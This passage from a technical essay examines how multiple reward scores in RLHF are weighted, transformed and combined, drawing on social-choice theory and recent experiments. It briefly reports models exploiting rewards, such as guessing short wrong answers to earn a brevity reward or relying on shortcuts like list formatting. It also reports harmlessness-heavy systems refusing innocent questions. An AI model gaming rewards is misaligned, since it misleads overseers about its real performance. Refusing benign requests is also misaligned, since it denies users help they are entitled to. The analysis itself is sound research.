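With weights of 1 and 0.3, whitening makes the smaller weight negative once the correlation between the rewards exceeds 0.55. Olaleye and colleagues saw this reversal when they trained a model on mathematics with rewards for accuracy and format that were nearly identical by construction. The format reward fell from 0.67 to 0.13 during training. A plain sum of standardised rewards keeps positive weights positive.

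Whitening also had limited benefits. In the tool-use experiments with three and four rewards, it raised the average training reward by nearly 4% compared with GDPO, but accuracy on new problems was slightly lower. The method also standardised rewards across the batch instead of within each group, so whitening may not explain all the gain in training reward.

Olaleye and colleagues acknowledge that correlated rewards need no correction if developers mean the weights to apply to the rewards themselves. We can't tell from a correlation whether two rewards measure one good thing twice or two good things that usually occur together. If Ann and Bob both love the cinema, their utilities from an evening out may be almost perfectly correlated, but a utilitarian still counts both. Similarly, accurate answers may tend to be clear, and a developer might value both qualities. Removing the overlap makes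 sense for politeness and courtesy, but we know that from what the words mean.

### From the worst option to the best

GDPO's unit came from an engineering problem, but economists have also tried to derive a unit from principles about fairness. Relative utilitarianism rescales each person's vNM utility so that their worst option gets 0 and their best gets 1, then adds the results. Dhillon and Mertens gave an axiomatic defence of this rule in 1999, using axioms that fix the weights Harsanyi's theorem leaves open.

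*Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* reaches the same rule from simpler axioms. It keeps the vNM axioms and the strong Pareto condition, and adds anonymity, which requires the overall ranking to stay the same if people swap preferences. Two more axioms limit which other options can affect a comparison. The first is that removing options from the menu never changes the ranking of those that remain. The second is that preferences about an option outside the menu don't matter if, for each person, some lottery over the other options would be exactly as good.

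The equal weights come from a simple case. Suppose one option is the best for Ann and the worst for Bob, and another is the reverse. The axioms imply that neither is better overall, because the two are mirror images. By Harsanyi's theorem, the first option's overall utility is $a_1 \times 1 + a_2 \times 0$ and the second's is $a_1 \times 0 + a_2 \times 1$, plus the same constant in each case. These utilities are equal only if $a_1 = a_2$. The other axioms extend the equal weights to menus without such extreme options.

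The paper also covers people with identical or exactly opposed preferences, for whom Dhillon and Mertens gave no formula. This could be useful for objectives, since some, such as brevity and length, are exact opposites. The paper also derives a second rule, which takes the worst and best options from the current menu instead of from everything that could happen.

Its opening example, due to Pearce, shows how much depends on this choice. Five children face two options. In one, four of them get 1,001 toys each and the fifth dies of an illness. In the other, the four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth is cured. If these are the only options, the second rule gives each child 1 for the option they prefer and 0 for the other, so the extra toys win by 4 to 1. Under the first rule, the scale also covers outcomes in which each of the other children dies. One toy out of a thousand is worth almost nothing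 on that scale, so the cure wins. Standardising within a group of two responses has the same defect as the second rule, because it makes every difference the same size.

The wider scale has less obvious effects in a second example from the paper, in which a company could charge students and other adults different prices. With different prices, students gain \$10,000 in total from buying the product and other adults gain \$61,250. With a single price, students gain \$2,500 and other adults gain \$80,000, which is a larger total in dollars. But each group could gain far more if the product sold at cost, and relative utilitarianism measures gains as a share of that maximum. Switching from different prices to a single price lowers the students' share from 0.25 to 0.06 and raises the other adults' share only from 0.25 to 0.33. If the groups are equally large, relative utilitarianism therefore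 favours different prices.

Whether that answer is right depends on what the scale assumes. The axioms contain no information about how much anyone's welfare changes between their worst and best options. Anonymity and the restrictions on other options together treat that range as equally important for everyone. This makes sense as a way to give everyone an equal say, but it can mismeasure welfare, as it did when Ann's range covered 60 units of welfare and Bob's covered 20. Alamdari and colleagues use the same 0-to-1 scale for policies but then turn to voting methods, which depend on how each person ranks the policies and not on how large anyone's gains are.

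Anonymity is also harder to defend for objectives than for people. It expresses impartiality between people, but applied to helpfulness and harmlessness, it would mean that the difference between the least and most helpful responses matters exactly as much as the difference between the most and least harmful ones. Developers may reasonably think that harm matters more.

Reward scores don't have a natural worst and best either. The most extreme scores are the hardest to estimate, yet on this scale they would set the unit for all the others. Suppose helpfulness and harmlessness scores each span 10 points, and the developers then discover a far more dangerous kind of response that extends the harmlessness range to 50. After rescaling, every ordinary difference in harmlessness would count for a fifth of what it did before, so discovering a greater danger would make the system less careful about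 lesser ones.

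## Why add the scores themselves and not some transformation of them?

After choosing weights, developers can add the scores as they are or transform them first. An increasing transformation, which gives higher numbers to higher scores, keeps the responses in the same order on each objective but can reverse their order by total score.

Suppose we measure scores from a common reference response, which scores 0 on both objectives. Response A scores 4 for helpfulness and −1 for harmlessness, and response B scores 1 for each. With equal weights, A wins 3 to 2. If we instead replace each score $r$ with $\ln \sigma(r)$, the logarithm of the chance that a judge prefers the response to the reference, A's total becomes −0.02 − 1.31 = −1.33 and B's becomes −0.313 − 0.313 = −0.63, so B wins. The transformation shrinks A's lead in helpfulness from 3 to 0.30, but its deficit in harmlessness only from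 2 to 1.

### Good in every respect

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) proposed this log-sigmoid transformation in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, objecting that raw Bradley–Terry scores miss diminishing returns. Suppose the reference is already a good response, and judges prefer response A to it 99% of the time and response B 99.9% of the time. People would see little difference between A and B, yet B scores 2.3 points higher, the same gap as between a response that ties with the reference and one that beats it 91% of the time.

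Such gaps have a large effect in training. If developers maximise a utility $u$ minus a penalty of strength $\gamma$ for moving away from the original system $\pi_0$, the best system is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{u(x,y)/\gamma}.$$

With $\gamma = 1$ and raw scores as utilities, the 2.3-point lead means that training multiplies the ratio of the second response's probability to the first's by ten. With the transformed scores, training multiplies that ratio by 1.01. Wang and colleagues also doubt that a reward model can reliably tell two such responses apart.

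To derive the transformation, they start from a goal. The trained system should respond as the original system would, given that its response is good. By Bayes' rule, this means multiplying the original probability of each response by the chance that the response is good, raised to the power $1/\gamma$ if we want to adjust the strength. Comparing this with the formula above gives $u = \ln P(\text{good})$. If "good" means that a judge would prefer the response to the reference, the Bradley–Terry model supplies the probability, and

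$$u(x,y) = \ln \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r^{\text{ref}}(x)\big).$$

With several objectives, the response should be good on all of them. Wang and colleagues assume that, for a given prompt and response, the judgements on different objectives are independent. The chance of passing every test is then a product, and its logarithm is a sum:

$$u(x,y) = \sum_k \ln \sigma\big(r_k(x,y) - r_k^{\text{ref}}(x)\big).$$

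With $\gamma = 1$, the new system works like a filter on the original system's drafts. One judge per objective compares each draft with the reference, and the draft is kept only if every judge prefers it. A is kept 26% of the time and B 53%, so if the original system wrote A and B equally often, the new one would write B twice as often as A. Training on raw totals would instead make A 2.7 times as common as B.

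A's raw total, like any equal-weight sum of Bradley–Terry scores, depends only on what the two judges choose when they agree. The transformed total also includes the 72% of cases in which they disagree, counting them as failures.

The reference matters because Bradley–Terry scores can shift by a different constant for each prompt. The shift cancels when we compare raw totals, but not after we transform the scores nonlinearly. Suppose we choose a more helpful reference, so that both helpfulness scores fall by 3. A then has scores of 1 and −1, and B has −2 and 1. A still leads by one point on raw totals, and it now also wins after the transformation, by −1.63 to −2.44.

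The transformation is nearly linear well below the reference and flattens out above it. With a lower reference for helpfulness, the helpfulness reward flattens sooner and training concentrates on harmlessness. Choosing references therefore largely replaces choosing weights. Wang and colleagues adjust the references to shift this balance and don't weight the transformed scores, because they see no clear interpretation for such weights.

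### The helpfulness and harmlessness experiments

Wang and colleagues tested the method on a small version of Google's PaLM 2, with a helpfulness reward model based on 44,000 comparisons and a harmlessness reward model based on 42,000. They first trained on one objective at a time. For harmlessness, the reference was the score of a refusal such as "I can't answer that". For helpfulness, it was the estimated 85th percentile of the original system's scores on each prompt.

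Two separate evaluators, a larger reward model and another version of PaLM 2, favoured the systems trained on transformed scores, however far training had moved them from the original. Systems trained on raw scores also relied more on shortcuts, such as formatting answers as lists or telling people to see a therapist. Both parts of the transformation were necessary. Subtracting the reference without bending the scale made no difference, and bending the scale around a fixed score of 0 made the results worse.

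They then combined the objectives by adding the transformed scores. For comparison, they tried weighted sums of raw scores with helpfulness weights from 0.1 to 0.9 and kept the best one. Adding transformed scores did better than this best raw sum, both in training and when the original system wrote up to 191 responses and returned the one with the highest total. The second test involves no further training, so the gain can't come only from making training more stable.

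However, a response counted as a win only if it beat the original system's median on *both* objectives. Wang and colleagues derived the transformation from almost the same goal. The experiments are good evidence that the method achieves this goal, but they don't support adopting it if one thinks that a large gain in helpfulness can make up for slightly more harm.

### Later transformations

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, compared the log-sigmoid transformation with alternatives, using a single reward model and the language model Gemma 2 2B. A judge model compared each trained system with the one it started from, with an adjustment for length:

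| Reward used in training | Win rate against the starting system |
|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.1% |
| Log-sigmoid of the centred score | 47.6% |
| Score rescaled by its running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
| Sigmoid of the centred score | 70.8% |

The log-sigmoid transformation avoided the collapse that raw scores caused, but left the system slightly worse than before training. The transformation that performed best, which Fu and colleagues call Preference as Reward, uses the chance of beating the reference instead of its logarithm. This chance lies between 0 and 1, while its logarithm has no lower limit. They argue that bounded rewards help the critic, a second model that predicts future reward during training. In line with this, the benefit was smaller with GRPO, which has no critic. Preference as Reward also did little to improve the best version reached during training and mainly delayed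 the decline that followed.

So this is evidence more about stable training than about how much a better response is worth, and even the stability depends on the setting. In *SHIFT* (2026), a study of video generation, the sigmoid nearly erased the differences between rewards and stalled training, so the final method used raw scores and clipped extreme training signals.

Fu and colleagues did not combine objectives. When objectives are combined, adding sigmoids and adding their logarithms can favour different responses. For example, one response might score 4 and −3 on two objectives, while another matches the reference on both. The chances of beating the reference add up to 0.98 + 0.05 = 1.03 for the first and 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 for the second, so adding sigmoids favours the first. But the first beats the reference on both objectives only 5% of the time, against 25% for the second, so adding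 logarithms favours the second.

*Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* uses a different curve, which replaces a positive score $r$ with $\ln(1+r)$ and a negative score $r$ with $2r$. The main experiment applied it only to harmlessness scores. In our example, A would then win by 2 to 1.69. If we transformed both objectives, B would win by 1.39 to −0.39.

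A judge model rated the resulting system more harmless than one trained on the plain sum in 75% of comparisons that weren't ties, and more helpful in 52%. Removing the doubling of negative scores lowered the helpfulness figure to 7%. Removing the logarithm instead raised it to 60% but lowered the harmlessness figure to 65%. The heavier penalty for low scores therefore seems to matter more than diminishing returns to high ones. The plain sum also used equal weights, so a different weight on harmlessness might have achieved some of the same gain. The curve bends at a raw score of 0, which can represent a different standard for each prompt.

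### A new description or a new policy

The choice of transformation doesn't matter if developers adjust the combining rule to match, because, as Weymark points out, a sum is only one way to represent an ordering. If they record each score as $e^r$ and multiply instead of adding, A still wins, because the product is $e$ raised to the old total. If they record $\ln \sigma(r)$, they can convert each number back to $r$ before adding. Both cases change only the description. But if they add the $\ln \sigma(r)$ values without converting them back, they have changed the rule, and B wins.

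Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, give a formula that shows how the rule affects training. For a small step of size $\eta$, the change in an objective's average reward $r_k$ is approximately

$$\eta \times \text{Cov}(r_k, s),$$

where $s$ is the combined score and the covariance is positive if the two tend to rise together. Suppose a system currently writes A and B equally often. With raw totals, the covariance is 0.75 for helpfulness and −0.5 for harmlessness, so training makes the system more helpful and less harmless. With log-sigmoid totals, the figures are −0.53 and 0.35, and training does the opposite.

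Developers also have to average the totals before transforming them, as with the cubed utilities in the fruit example. If training instead averages $e$ raised to each response's total, a system that earns 4 half the time and 0 the other half beats one that always earns 3, although its average total is only 2.

Products have the same problem, which we can illustrate with numbers that fit an example in *AETDICE* (2026). One response earns rewards of 9 and 1, another earns 1 and 9, and a third earns 4 and 4. No weighted sum ranks the balanced response first, because it loses by 8 to 10 with equal weights, and unequal weights only help one of the lopsided responses. If we multiply the rewards of each response, the balanced one wins by 16 to 9. But if we average over responses before multiplying, a system that alternates between the lopsided responses earns 5 on each objective, for a product of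 25. It looks balanced on average, although no user gets a balanced response.

### Minimums, medians and products

Other rules combine the scores without adding them. They need different information about what the scores mean:

| Rule | What has to be meaningful | Winner in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | A rate of exchange between the units, but no zero | A |
| Minimum: use the lowest score | Comparisons of level, such as whether a helpfulness of 1 is higher than a harmlessness of 1 | B |
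| Median: use the middle score | Comparisons of level, and a common unit if we average two middle scores | A, since the median of two scores is their average |
| Product | A zero for each objective, with all scores positive, but no common unit | Depends on the zeros |
| Tchebycheff: minimise the largest weighted shortfall from an ideal | An ideal level for each objective and a rate of exchange | Depends on the ideal |

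Which response has the higher minimum depends on where each scale's zero is. If we lower both helpfulness scores by 5, A's minimum is still −1 but B's falls to −4, so A wins. But applying the same strictly increasing function to every score never changes which response has the higher minimum.

Multiplying the scores doesn't require a common unit, because multiplying every helpfulness score by 10 multiplies every product by 10 and leaves the ranking unchanged, but the ranking does depend on where zero is set. If we add 2 to every score in the example, B wins by 9 to 6. If we add 10, A wins by 126 to 121. And if we allow negative scores, a response that scores −3 on both objectives gets 9 and beats one that scores 2 on both, which gets 4.

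One solution is to measure each objective from its lowest possible value before multiplying. *OneTrans-GSR* (2026), which describes a ranking system, does something similar within each group of outputs. It rescales scores to about 0 to 1 and imposes a small positive floor so that one bad score can't reduce the whole product to zero. The worst output in the group then sets the zero point. Tchebycheff rules need an ideal point instead, which *GraphAllocBench* (2026) has to estimate during training.

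There are also rules between the average and the minimum. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, combine the rewards of $N$ people with

$$\frac{1}{\alpha}\ln\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_i e^{\alpha r_i}\right).$$

This approaches the average as $\alpha$ approaches 0 and the minimum as $\alpha$ approaches minus infinity. For our two objectives, A wins when $\alpha$ is above about −0.16, and B wins when it is below. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't affect the choice, but doubling every score has the same effect on the choice as doubling $\alpha$.

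In practice, the choice of rule has sometimes made little difference. Williams (2024), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning from AI Feedback*, trained separate reward models for principles such as factuality and conciseness, and combined them in seven ways, including a weighted sum, the minimum, the median and a product. The six rules that Williams compared on predicting human preferences did about equally well. When Williams used the rules to train a version of GPT-2, the differences in results were indistinguishable from noise. But the rules differ mainly on responses that score well on some principles and badly on others, and an overall win rate on ordinary prompts can hide a difference that affects only a few of those prompts.

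Liang and colleagues also found almost no difference between sums and products for helpfulness and safety, with average ratings of 3.26 and 3.25 on one test set and identical averages on two others. With rewards for correct answers and correct formatting, the better method on science questions depended on the base model. The product led by 44.4 to 41.4 with one model, and the sum led by 63.2 to 54.3 with another.

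The rule can matter much more if one reward is easier to earn. Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, rewarded a model for solving mathematics problems and for using fewer than 200 tokens (words or pieces of words). The success rate is the share of problems solved in at least one of four attempts:

| Training reward | Success rate | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 63.4% | 310 |
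| Equal-weight sum | 22.0% | 9 |
| 90% correctness, 10% brevity | 21.3% | 9 |
| Minimum | 21.9% | 9 |
| Brevity counts only if the answer is correct | 58.1% | 175 |

With the first three combined rewards, the model learned to guess without working anything out. Transforming the scores before adding them wouldn't have helped, because any increasing transformation of a reward that is always 0 or 1 only changes its zero and unit. Unlike these, the last rule makes the value of brevity depend on correctness. It also needs one objective to come first. Li and colleagues choose that objective automatically by training briefly on each reward alone and picking the one that changes the model least. They leave open what to do when several objectives deserve priority.

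The minimum did badly even though it never rewards a short wrong answer, possibly because a bare guess is sometimes right and is much easier to learn than a short correct solution. So the best rule for judging finished responses may not be the best one for training. Lu and Jiang's comparison of nine methods supports this. On one small model, accuracy fell from its peak under nearly all of them while conciseness and clarity improved. On another model trained the same way, only the weighted sum had this problem.

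### What could favour one transformation?

Choices between lotteries are the most relevant evidence for applying Harsanyi's theorem, because they can reveal vNM utilities. Take the earlier question about responses that score 2, 1 and 0, with scores now measured relative to the reference. If a rater's vNM utilities are the raw scores, the rater is indifferent between the middle response and a lottery with a 50% chance of the best response and a 50% chance of the worst. The chance of the best response would have to be 61% if the sigmoids are the vNM utilities, and 67% if the log-sigmoid scores are. Wang and colleagues derived their transformation from a training goal, not from choices like these, so we have no more reason to treat the transformed scores as vNM utilities than the raw scores.

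Judgements about trade-offs can test a rule without lotteries. Starting from B, suppose harmlessness falls from 1 to 0. With equal weights on raw scores, one extra point of helpfulness makes up for the loss. With log-sigmoid scores, no gain in helpfulness is enough, because the fall lowers the total by 0.38 and even unlimited helpfulness would add only 0.31. Raters who accept some finite gain in helpfulness as compensation therefore reject the log-sigmoid rule with that reference. But their judgements may include mistakes developers want to avoid. When Williams fitted weights to human choices, the principle concerning sycophancy got a negative weight because people tended to choose the more sycophantic responses.

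Trade-offs between responses that are certain to occur also don't determine how to treat risk. The log-sigmoid total is the logarithm of the chance of passing every test, so the two rank single responses identically. But their averages can rank systems differently. If one system's responses always have a 40% chance of passing, and another's have a 90% chance half the time and a 10% chance the other half, the second has the higher average chance (50%), but the first has the higher average logarithm (−0.92 versus −1.20). Developers who want as many responses as possible to pass should average the chances, not the logarithms.

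Downstream evaluations compare the finished systems, so they measure what developers ultimately care about if the evaluators apply the right standard. However, they test a transformation together with a particular model and training method. *InfAlign* (2024) finds that the best transformation generally depends on the reward model, the original system and the procedure for producing responses after training. A developer who switches from returning the first response to returning the best of several may therefore need a different transformation, even if their standard for a good response hasn't changed.

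## What can justify a weighted sum, with or without the theorem?

If developers accept Harsanyi's premises for their objectives, the theorem establishes that:

- some weighted sum of the objectives' vNM utilities, plus a constant, represents the overall ordering;
- the same weights apply to every lottery that the ordering covers;
- under the strong Pareto condition, we can choose weights that are all positive.

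It does not establish:

- which weights are right;
- that Bradley–Terry scores are the objectives' vNM utilities;
- that the total measures anyone's welfare.

Pitis calls the weights "context-free" because they don't depend on the situation or on what the system does next. If one overall ordering covers both medical questions and requests for jokes, a unit of harmlessness utility trades against helpfulness at the same rate in both. Developers who want to be stricter about medical harm therefore have to give careless medical advice a much lower harmlessness utility than a careless joke.

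Pitis relies only on Pareto indifference, so the weights can be negative. Pitis allows this deliberately, so that a sociopath's preference for an option can count against it. Developers might likewise give a negative weight to a reward model that detects flattery.

The theorem also leaves the choice of weights open. *Utilitarian Theorems and Equivalence of Utility Theories* proves the converse as well, that every weighted sum of vNM utilities satisfies Pareto indifference. If two lotteries have the same expected utility on each objective, they have the same total whatever the weights are. So weights of 1 and 1 satisfy the premises, and so do weights of 1 and 1,000. We could work out the weights from an overall ordering if we had one, but developers usually don't, and they choose weights to create one.

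### When the weights are unique

Suppose we do have an overall utility function and a utility function for each objective, and two different sets of weights both fit. Subtracting one formula from the other cancels the overall utility and leaves a weighted sum of the objectives' utilities that has the same value for every lottery. At least one objective has a nonzero coefficient in this sum, so we can solve for its utility in terms of the others. The weights are therefore unique unless one objective's utility is a weighted sum of the others' plus a constant. In that case they are never unique, because we can replace some of that objective's weight with weight on the others.

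For example, developers might score helpfulness, accuracy and quality, with quality defined as the average of the other two. If the overall utility is helpfulness plus accuracy, the weights on the three scores could be 1, 1 and 0, or 0, 0 and 2, or 2, 2 and −2. The weight on accuracy could therefore be 1, 0 or 2, so there is no single answer to how much accuracy counts.

d'Aspremont and Mongin describe a condition, called Independent Prospects, that rules this out. For every individual, there must be a pair of lotteries between which that individual has a preference and everyone else is indifferent. Applied to objectives, it also shows how to find a weight. Suppose two versions of a chatbot have the same expected utility for harmlessness, and the second is higher by 0.2 for helpfulness and by 0.6 overall. The weight on helpfulness must be 3.

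These weights are unique only for given utility scales. If we halve all the helpfulness utilities, the weight on helpfulness doubles. Even with those scales fixed, if the overall ordering has no particular scale, we can multiply all the weights by the same positive number. *Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism* (2020) states uniqueness in this form for a related model in which people also have different beliefs.

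### Finding efficient policies

Developers can also defend a weighted sum as a way to search for good policies, without claiming that the scores are vNM utilities. We can plot each policy they could produce as a point, with its average helpfulness score on the horizontal axis and its average harmlessness score on the vertical axis. The Pareto-optimal policies, also called efficient, lie along the upper-right edge of these points.

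Suppose the achievable points form a convex set, meaning that every point on the straight line between any two of them is also achievable. The set is convex if developers can mix policies. For example, if one policy averages 4 for helpfulness and 0 for harmlessness, and another averages 0 and 4, choosing between them with a fair coin at the start of each conversation gives averages of 2 and 2. Biased coins give the other points on the line between the two policies.

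On the graph, the points that are better than a given efficient policy on both scores form a region that contains no achievable point. This region and the achievable set are both convex, and two convex sets that don't overlap always have a straight line between them. Here the line passes through the efficient policy. It can't slope upwards, because it would then cut through the region of better points, which extends without limit to the right and upwards. So it slopes downwards or is horizontal or vertical. All the points on such a line have the same weighted total for some pair of non-negative weights, and no achievable point has a higher total. Every efficient policy therefore maximises some weighted sum.

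For example, suppose the achievable averages fill a quarter-circle of radius 5, with its centre at zero on both scores. The policy with averages of 3 and 4 lies on the curved edge. With weights of 3 and 4, its total is 25, the highest possible, while the policy at 4 and 3 gets 24. If we swap the weights, the policy at 4 and 3 has the highest total. Developers can reach any point on the curved edge by changing the weights. If part of that edge were straight, one choice of weights would give all the policies on that part the same highest total, so developers couldn't use the sum to choose between them.

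The argument starts with a policy and derives its weights, so it gives no reason to prefer one set of weights to another. But developers may not need such a reason, because they can treat the weights as search settings. They can train policies with several different sets of weights, compare the finished systems and keep the one they like best.

This defence still depends on the scores. A policy is efficient only with respect to particular average scores, and a different scale can change which policies are efficient. In the medicine example, the chatbot that gambles has a higher average score than the one that always gives a plain answer, yet a cautious rater prefers the plain answer.

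The reward models may also be wrong. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) compares systems trained with different balances between helpfulness and harmlessness, then rescores them with reward models not used in training. On Anthropic's public helpfulness and harmlessness data, systems with a heavy weight on harmlessness refused innocent questions, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt. The harmlessness model used in training gave these refusals high scores, while the new one gave them low scores. Under the new scores, the half of the edge that favoured harmlessness got worse on *both* objectives. The problem did not arise on a second dataset, whose prompts were harmful and should be refused.

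The argument also covers only the best policy for a given sum. On the quarter-circle, a developer who cares about whichever objective is doing worst would choose averages of about 3.5 and 3.5, and equal weights lead to the same choice. But suppose training falls short and produces either a policy at 4.8 and 1 or one at 2.8 and 2.8. The first has the higher sum, 5.8 against 5.6, but this developer would much prefer the second. Skalse and Abate argue that a reward function should match the developer's ranking of all policies, because training in complex settings often fails to find the best one.

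The set of policies that training can reach may not be convex either. Averaging the parameters of two networks doesn't average their behaviour, and one network may be too small to reproduce a mixture of two others. Training changes a network in small steps from its starting point, so it may never reach some behaviours that the network could produce. A system that always gives its most probable response can't randomise.

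Suppose developers can train only three networks, whose average scores are those from the earlier example: 9 and 1, 1 and 9, and 4 and 4. The balanced network is efficient, but no weighted sum ranks it first. The developers could make the set of achievable average scores convex by choosing among the networks at random, but those who want every user to get a balanced chatbot don't accept average scores as the standard.

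### One decision-maker, several attributes

Decision analysts faced a similar problem when advising people whose choices had several consequences, such as cost and pollution. They asked when one person's vNM utility for a whole outcome is a sum of separate utilities for its attributes. Fishburn (1965), in *Independence in Utility Theory with Whole Product Sets*, gave a condition stated entirely in terms of gambles. He noted that most procedures for rating people and products rely on some such condition, "often implicitly".

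*Graphical models for preference and utility* (Bacchus and Grove, 2013) calls the condition additive independence, drawing on a 1976 textbook by Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa. It requires the decision-maker to be indifferent between any two lotteries that have the same probabilities for each attribute taken separately, even if the attributes are combined differently. Utility is additive exactly when this condition holds.

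A short proof for two attributes shows why. Choose reference levels $x_0$ and $y_0$. One lottery gives $(x,y)$ or $(x_0,y_0)$ with equal chances, and another gives $(x,y_0)$ or $(x_0,y)$ with equal chances. In both, the first attribute is equally likely to be $x$ or $x_0$, and the second is equally likely to be $y$ or $y_0$. By additive independence the lotteries are equally good, so

$$u(x,y) + u(x_0,y_0) = u(x,y_0) + u(x_0,y).$$

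Rearranging gives

$$u(x,y) = u(x,y_0) + \big[u(x_0,y) - u(x_0,y_0)\big].$$

The first term depends only on $x$ and the bracket only on $y$, so the utility is a sum. Conversely, the expected value of such a sum depends only on each attribute's own probabilities.

This result starts from the preferences of one decision-maker, such as the system's developer, and derives separate utilities for helpfulness and harmlessness from them. Unlike Harsanyi's theorem, it doesn't require helpfulness or harmlessness to have its own ordering of lotteries. Both utilities come from a single utility function, so they share a unit. Suppose the developer considers the most helpful but most harmful response possible exactly as good as a lottery with a 20% chance of the best response on both counts and an 80% chance of the worst. If the worst has utility 0 and the best has utility 1, the full range of helpfulness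 is worth 0.2 and the full range of harmlessness is worth 0.8.

Additive independence alone doesn't justify adding raw scores, because the separate utilities can be any functions of the scores, including curved ones such as $1-e^{-r}$. A weighted sum of the raw scores also requires that the decision-maker care only about each score's average.

### When harm depends on persuasion

Additive independence is often false for advice, because dangerous advice does more damage if people follow it. Suppose developers have one reward model for soundness and another for persuasiveness. Users who follow sound advice gain 1 unit each, and users who follow dangerous advice lose 5. If the chatbot sounds hesitant, 20% of users follow its advice, and if it sounds confident, 80% do. The average effects per user are:

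| | Hesitant | Confident |
|---|---|---|
| Sound advice | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Dangerous advice | −1 | −4 |

Suppose one chatbot is confident when its advice is sound and hesitant when its advice is dangerous, and another does the opposite. If half of each chatbot's advice is dangerous, both are confident half the time, so each attribute has the same probabilities for both chatbots. Any sum of a soundness score and a persuasiveness score then gives them the same average score, whatever the weights and however we transform each score. But the first chatbot has an average effect of −0.1 and the second has an average effect of −1.9.

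Developers could fix this by changing what they score. One reward model could estimate the benefit from sound advice and another the harm from dangerous advice, each accounting for how many people would follow the advice. The effects in the table would then be a plain sum of the two scores. But each score would have to depend on both the content and the tone of a response, so the objectives would be harder to rate separately.

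They could also let the weights depend on a third attribute. Bacchus and Grove study *conditional* additive independence, in which two attributes contribute separately once we fix the level of a third. Confidence and brevity might contribute separately both among sound responses and among dangerous ones. Confidence would then add 0.6 to a sound response and subtract 3 from a dangerous one.

### Products and reversals

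Bacchus and Grove give a milder example. Someone assigns utility 5 to being healthy and wealthy, 2 to being healthy only, 1 to being wealthy only and 0 to being neither. This person always prefers health to illness and wealth to poverty. But expected utility is 2 if all four combinations are equally likely, and 2.5 if there is an even chance of having both or neither. The separate probabilities of health and wealth are the same in both cases, so additive independence fails.

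This person does satisfy a weaker condition, utility independence. Keeney (1976), in *Utility Independence Properties on Overlapping Attributes*, defines an attribute as utility independent if preferences between lotteries over that attribute alone don't depend on the levels at which the others are fixed. If this holds for every attribute and every group of attributes, the utility is either a sum or a product, apart from a constant. Here it is a product, with factors of 3 for health, 1 for illness, 2 for wealth and 1 for poverty. Multiplying the factors and subtracting 1 gives the utilities 5, 2, 1 and 0.

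If utility is a product and one factor becomes negative, raising the other makes the outcome worse. Fishburn and Keeney (1975), in *Generalized Utility Independence and Some Implications*, used this to argue for sums. They derived additive, multiplicative and more general "quasi-additive" utility functions from different independence assumptions. They showed that if utility has no upper or lower limit, either the additive form holds or preferences over some attribute reverse.

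This may be the best theoretical argument for adding objectives. Bradley–Terry scores are unbounded, and a developer might think that more helpfulness is always better, however harmful the response. But both assumptions are doubtful. A score can be unbounded even if the value of what it measures is bounded, since a response can hardly be better than completely harmless. We also sometimes want reversals, as in the advice example, where persuasiveness makes sound advice better and dangerous advice worse.

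### Fitting weights to overall judgements

Developers can also let raters' overall judgements determine the weights. They train a reward model for each objective as usual, and then ask raters which response is better *all things considered*. If $\Delta r_1$ and $\Delta r_2$ are response A's leads over response B on two objectives, the simplest model of these judgements is

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(w_1 \Delta r_1 + w_2 \Delta r_2).$$

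The developers choose the weights that make the raters' choices most probable. Suppose raters prefer A overall 67% of the time when it leads by 1.39 on helpfulness and ties on harmlessness. Those are odds of 2 to 1, which correspond to a total lead of 0.69, so the weight on helpfulness is 0.5. Suppose they split evenly when A has the same lead on helpfulness but trails by 1.10 on harmlessness. The total lead is then zero, so the weight on harmlessness must be 0.63.

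We can use these weights to predict how raters will choose between new pairs. If A leads by 2.77 on helpfulness and trails by 1.10 on harmlessness, its total lead is again 0.69, so raters should choose A 67% of the time. If they choose A only half the time, the second 1.39 points of helpfulness added nothing, and a fixed exchange rate is wrong for these responses.

This method also corrects for changes in rater noise. If clearer guidelines double every difference in harmlessness scores and the overall judgements stay the same, refitting the weights will halve the weight on harmlessness.

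The test has to use pairs in which the objectives conflict, though, because the other pairs don't test the weights. Developers often report accuracy, which *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) defines as the share of unseen pairs in which the chosen response scores higher, with ties counting as half. Suppose that in 80 of 100 pairs one response is better on both objectives and raters always choose it, while in the other 20 the objectives conflict. A sum with any positive weights ranks all 80 correctly, so even if it does no better than chance on the other 20, its accuracy is 90%.

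Accuracy also doesn't depend on the sizes of the predicted leads, so any increasing transformation of the total gives the same accuracy. A stricter test compares predicted choice frequencies with actual ones. Developers can also add a term for responses that combine two traits, such as being both dangerous and persuasive, and see whether it improves predictions for new pairs. If it does, a sum of the two scores leaves out something that raters care about.

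Some recent reward models use both overall judgements and separate ratings, but they don't all learn the weights. In *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a teacher compares examples of behaviour under weights set in advance, and the reward model learns to predict those choices. The paper proves that training on the learned rewards leads to the best policy if the reward model matches the teacher's preferences perfectly. Developers can't use this result to decide which weights to give the teacher.

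Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, added two small output layers to the same language model, one to learn an overall Bradley–Terry score from chosen and rejected responses and one to predict ratings of attributes such as helpfulness, coherence and verbosity. They tested the scores by using them to pick the best of up to 405 responses to each prompt. The prompts were unlike the training data, and a larger reward model trained on human preferences judged the selected responses.

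When Zhang and colleagues trained the overall and attribute models separately and combined their scores, the combined score did worse in this test than an ordinary overall score. They put this down to the weaker attribute model, which had less data to learn from. Training both layers together did better than every method they compared it with. It also let a 7-billion-parameter model outperform a 70-billion-parameter baseline on the same attribute data.

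After joint training, though, the overall score alone did about as well as the average of all the scores. The attribute ratings seem to have helped mainly by improving what the shared model learned, so the experiment supports collecting separate ratings more than it supports summing them. Zhang and colleagues also used plain averages instead of fitted weights, which gives a point of verbosity as much credit as a point of coherence, and overall judgements might not support that equal weighting.

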